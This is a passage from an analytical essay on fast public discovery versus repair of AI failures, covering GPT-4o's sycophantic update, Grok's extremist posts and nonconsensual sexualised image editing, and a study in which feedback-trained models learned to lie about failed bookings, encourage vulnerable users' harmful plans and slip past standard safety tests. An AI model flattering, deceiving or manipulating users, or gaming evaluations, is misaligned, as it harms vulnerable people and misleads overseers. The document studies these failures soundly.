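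OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. After two days of monitoring, it concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the failure.

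One lesson OpenAI drew is that real use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone, that its tests miss. That is reasonable in general, but this case only partly supports it, because OpenAI's own testers had noticed the change in tone before the release.

### How users' ratings can create a fault

Usage data also helped cause the sycophancy. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI has the model answer a prompt, scores the answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

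A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the total scores are:

- Frank answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w
- Flattering answer: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

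The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. If one change raises w from 0 to 0.2, the frank answer still scores higher. If a second change raises w to 0.4, the flattering answer does, though neither change would have been enough alone. This fits OpenAI's early assessment that several changes that had each looked beneficial may together have caused the flattery.

OpenAI also says that it put too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A user may click thumbs-up because he enjoys hearing that his business plan is brilliant, then find out a year later that the praise was wrong.

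Ratings can reinforce bias in a similar way. In the job reference example, the manager can rate the letter, but Danielle, who bears the consequences, cannot. If he gives a thumbs-up to a letter that calls her "pleasant", similar letters become more likely. More ratings from managers would only strengthen this effect.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had demonstrated a more extreme version of the problem five months before the update. They took Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. After each round of conversations and ratings, the researchers trained the model again and repeated the process. They used four kinds of conversation:

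| Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks a politically slanted question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

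At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value honest advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a group in which only a minority of users were easily led. Even when these made up 2% of users, training on usage data produced a biased model. It learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving almost everyone else suitable advice.

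Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not detect the change, and they detected no difference after the training in which 2% of users were vulnerable. Average user ratings would not reveal it either, because the vulnerable users were pleased with the bad advice.

A developer could still find the fault by reading conversations. If nearly all of the vulnerable 2% got harmful advice, the rule of three implies that a random sample of about 150 therapy conversations would have a 95% chance of including at least one such case. But the developer would need conversations like those used in training, and Williams and colleagues point out that only the organisation that trained the model can check it on these.

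They also tried to prevent the problem by adding standard safety examples to the training data, but this barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer could have believed the repair had worked. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data was more effective in some situations. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead.

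The experiment shows what can go wrong, but not how often. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, and real people may not rate answers as the simulated ones did. They found similar effects in Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, but tested none of the most capable models of the time. OpenAI's experience five months later makes the basic mechanism more credible, although flattering users in general is much milder than singling out vulnerable people.

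### Grok and people who never used it

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it began to praise Hitler and post antisemitic abuse. xAI apologised and said that a faulty update had been active for about 16 hours. The update included instructions to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering, so Grok echoed the extremist views in them. xAI removed the instructions. It could probably have found the fault with a simple form of replay, by having Grok answer a few thousand old posts in private before the update went live.

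xAI launched an image generator, Grok Imagine, in July 2025. In late December, according to Mondaq's *A Grok And A Hard Place*, X let people use Grok to edit any image on the platform, including other users' photographs. Users soon had it remove the clothes from images of real women and children.

The research group AI Forensics studied images that Grok produced between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that 53% showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Vergnolle writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, a figure the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample.

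In findings published on 11 June 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, concluded that the companies behind Grok did not have valid consent to use people's personal information for sexualised images and had launched the tool without appropriate safeguards. Citing researchers, he said that Grok had at one point produced well over 6,000 of these images an hour, according to Global News' *Grok AI broke Canada’s laws, created 6K sexual deepfakes per hour*.

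The companies had done little to assess these risks in advance. Mondaq reports that they did not complete a privacy assessment of Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after its launch, and that the commissioner found the assessment did not accurately reflect the risks. EU law requires X to assess the systemic risks of its service, but none of its three risk reports covered Grok, according to Vergnolle.

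xAI did not need the public to discover this danger. Raghavan's explanation of the Gemini failure, published almost two years before Grok's, listed sexually explicit images and depictions of real people among the known traps of image generators. A tester could have tried the obvious requests on a photograph of a consenting adult. Grok had some safeguards, which users wrote prompts to evade, so the tester might have needed several attempts. A small trial would not have shown how many people would make such requests, or how fast the results would spread.

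The people in the pictures hadn't consented, and many had probably never used Grok. In that respect they were like Danielle, but Grok posted many of the pictures publicly, so the victims could find out about them and researchers could count them.

The repair was slow. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened an investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). By 15 January, X had told Ofcom that it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Reuters then found that Grok still produced sexualised images, even when users said the people in them had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

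In June, Dufresne recommended that xAI suspend the image generator until it could show that its safeguards worked. The company refused, but agreed to provide quarterly reports and independent audits, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. X disputed his findings and said it had taken all reasonable steps. By October, Ofcom had finished gathering evidence but had not decided whether X had broken British law.

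### Whether fast discovery brought fast repair

Defenders of broad release reply that a fault the public finds within days can also be gone within days, while a fault in a restricted model may go unnoticed for months. The dates are better evidence that developers withdraw faulty systems quickly than that they repair them quickly.

| Case | From release to the first major restriction | What followed |
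|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | About 16 hours | Microsoft never brought Tay back |
| Bing chat, 2023 | 10 days | Microsoft gradually allowed longer conversations |
| Gemini's images of people, 2024 | About 3 weeks | Google offered a new version to paying users 6 months later |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | 3 days | OpenAI restored the old version within about 5 days of the release |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, 2025 | Less than a day | xAI removed the instructions |
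| Grok's image editing, 2025–26 | About 3 weeks | Canada's commissioner considered the problem unresolved in June 2026 |

OpenAI and xAI could act quickly in 2025 because they could return to an earlier version or earlier instructions. Restoring the old GPT-4o removed the new fault without OpenAI having to work out how to train a less sycophantic model. Google had no earlier version of Gemini that drew people well, so it needed months.

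The company's willingness to act also mattered. X could have switched off the editing of other people's photographs on the first day, even without a better safeguard. The images were appearing on its own platform, so a lack of usage data does not explain the delay.

A quick fix also helps less when the harm is lasting. A user who laughed at ChatGPT's flattery was not harmed, but xAI cannot recall a sexualised picture of a child once people have copied it. At the peak rate the commissioner cited, Grok could have produced hundreds of thousands of images before xAI responded, even if it had responded within three days.

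### How the news selects cases

These six failures are an unrepresentative sample of broad releases, because journalists report a chatbot that praises Hitler but have little reason to report an update that works. OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, and most attracted far less attention than the sycophantic one.

A count of failures can be misleading when there are more broad releases than restricted ones. Suppose companies make 50 broad releases, of which six fail, and five restricted ones, of which one fails. If each failure gets one news story, there will be six times as many stories about broad releases, even though 12% of them fail, compared with 20% of restricted ones. Failures under restricted access are also easier for a company to keep private.

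Journalists are also more likely to report faults that are visible in a single picture or answer, such as an image of a Black Nazi soldier, than biases like the one in the job references. How quickly users exposed Gemini's errors is therefore a poor guide to how quickly they would expose most biases.

As with the restricted releases, nobody tried the alternative on the same system, so these cases can't show what a restriction would have done. The right test is also easy to name once the fault is known. The claim that a smaller trial would have been enough is strongest for Grok's image editing, because Google had already named the danger, and fairly strong for GPT-4o, because testers had raised doubts before the release. It is weaker for Tay, whose testers would have had to think like its attackers, and for Bing chat, whose worst behaviour appeared in conversations longer than many testers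 would have held.
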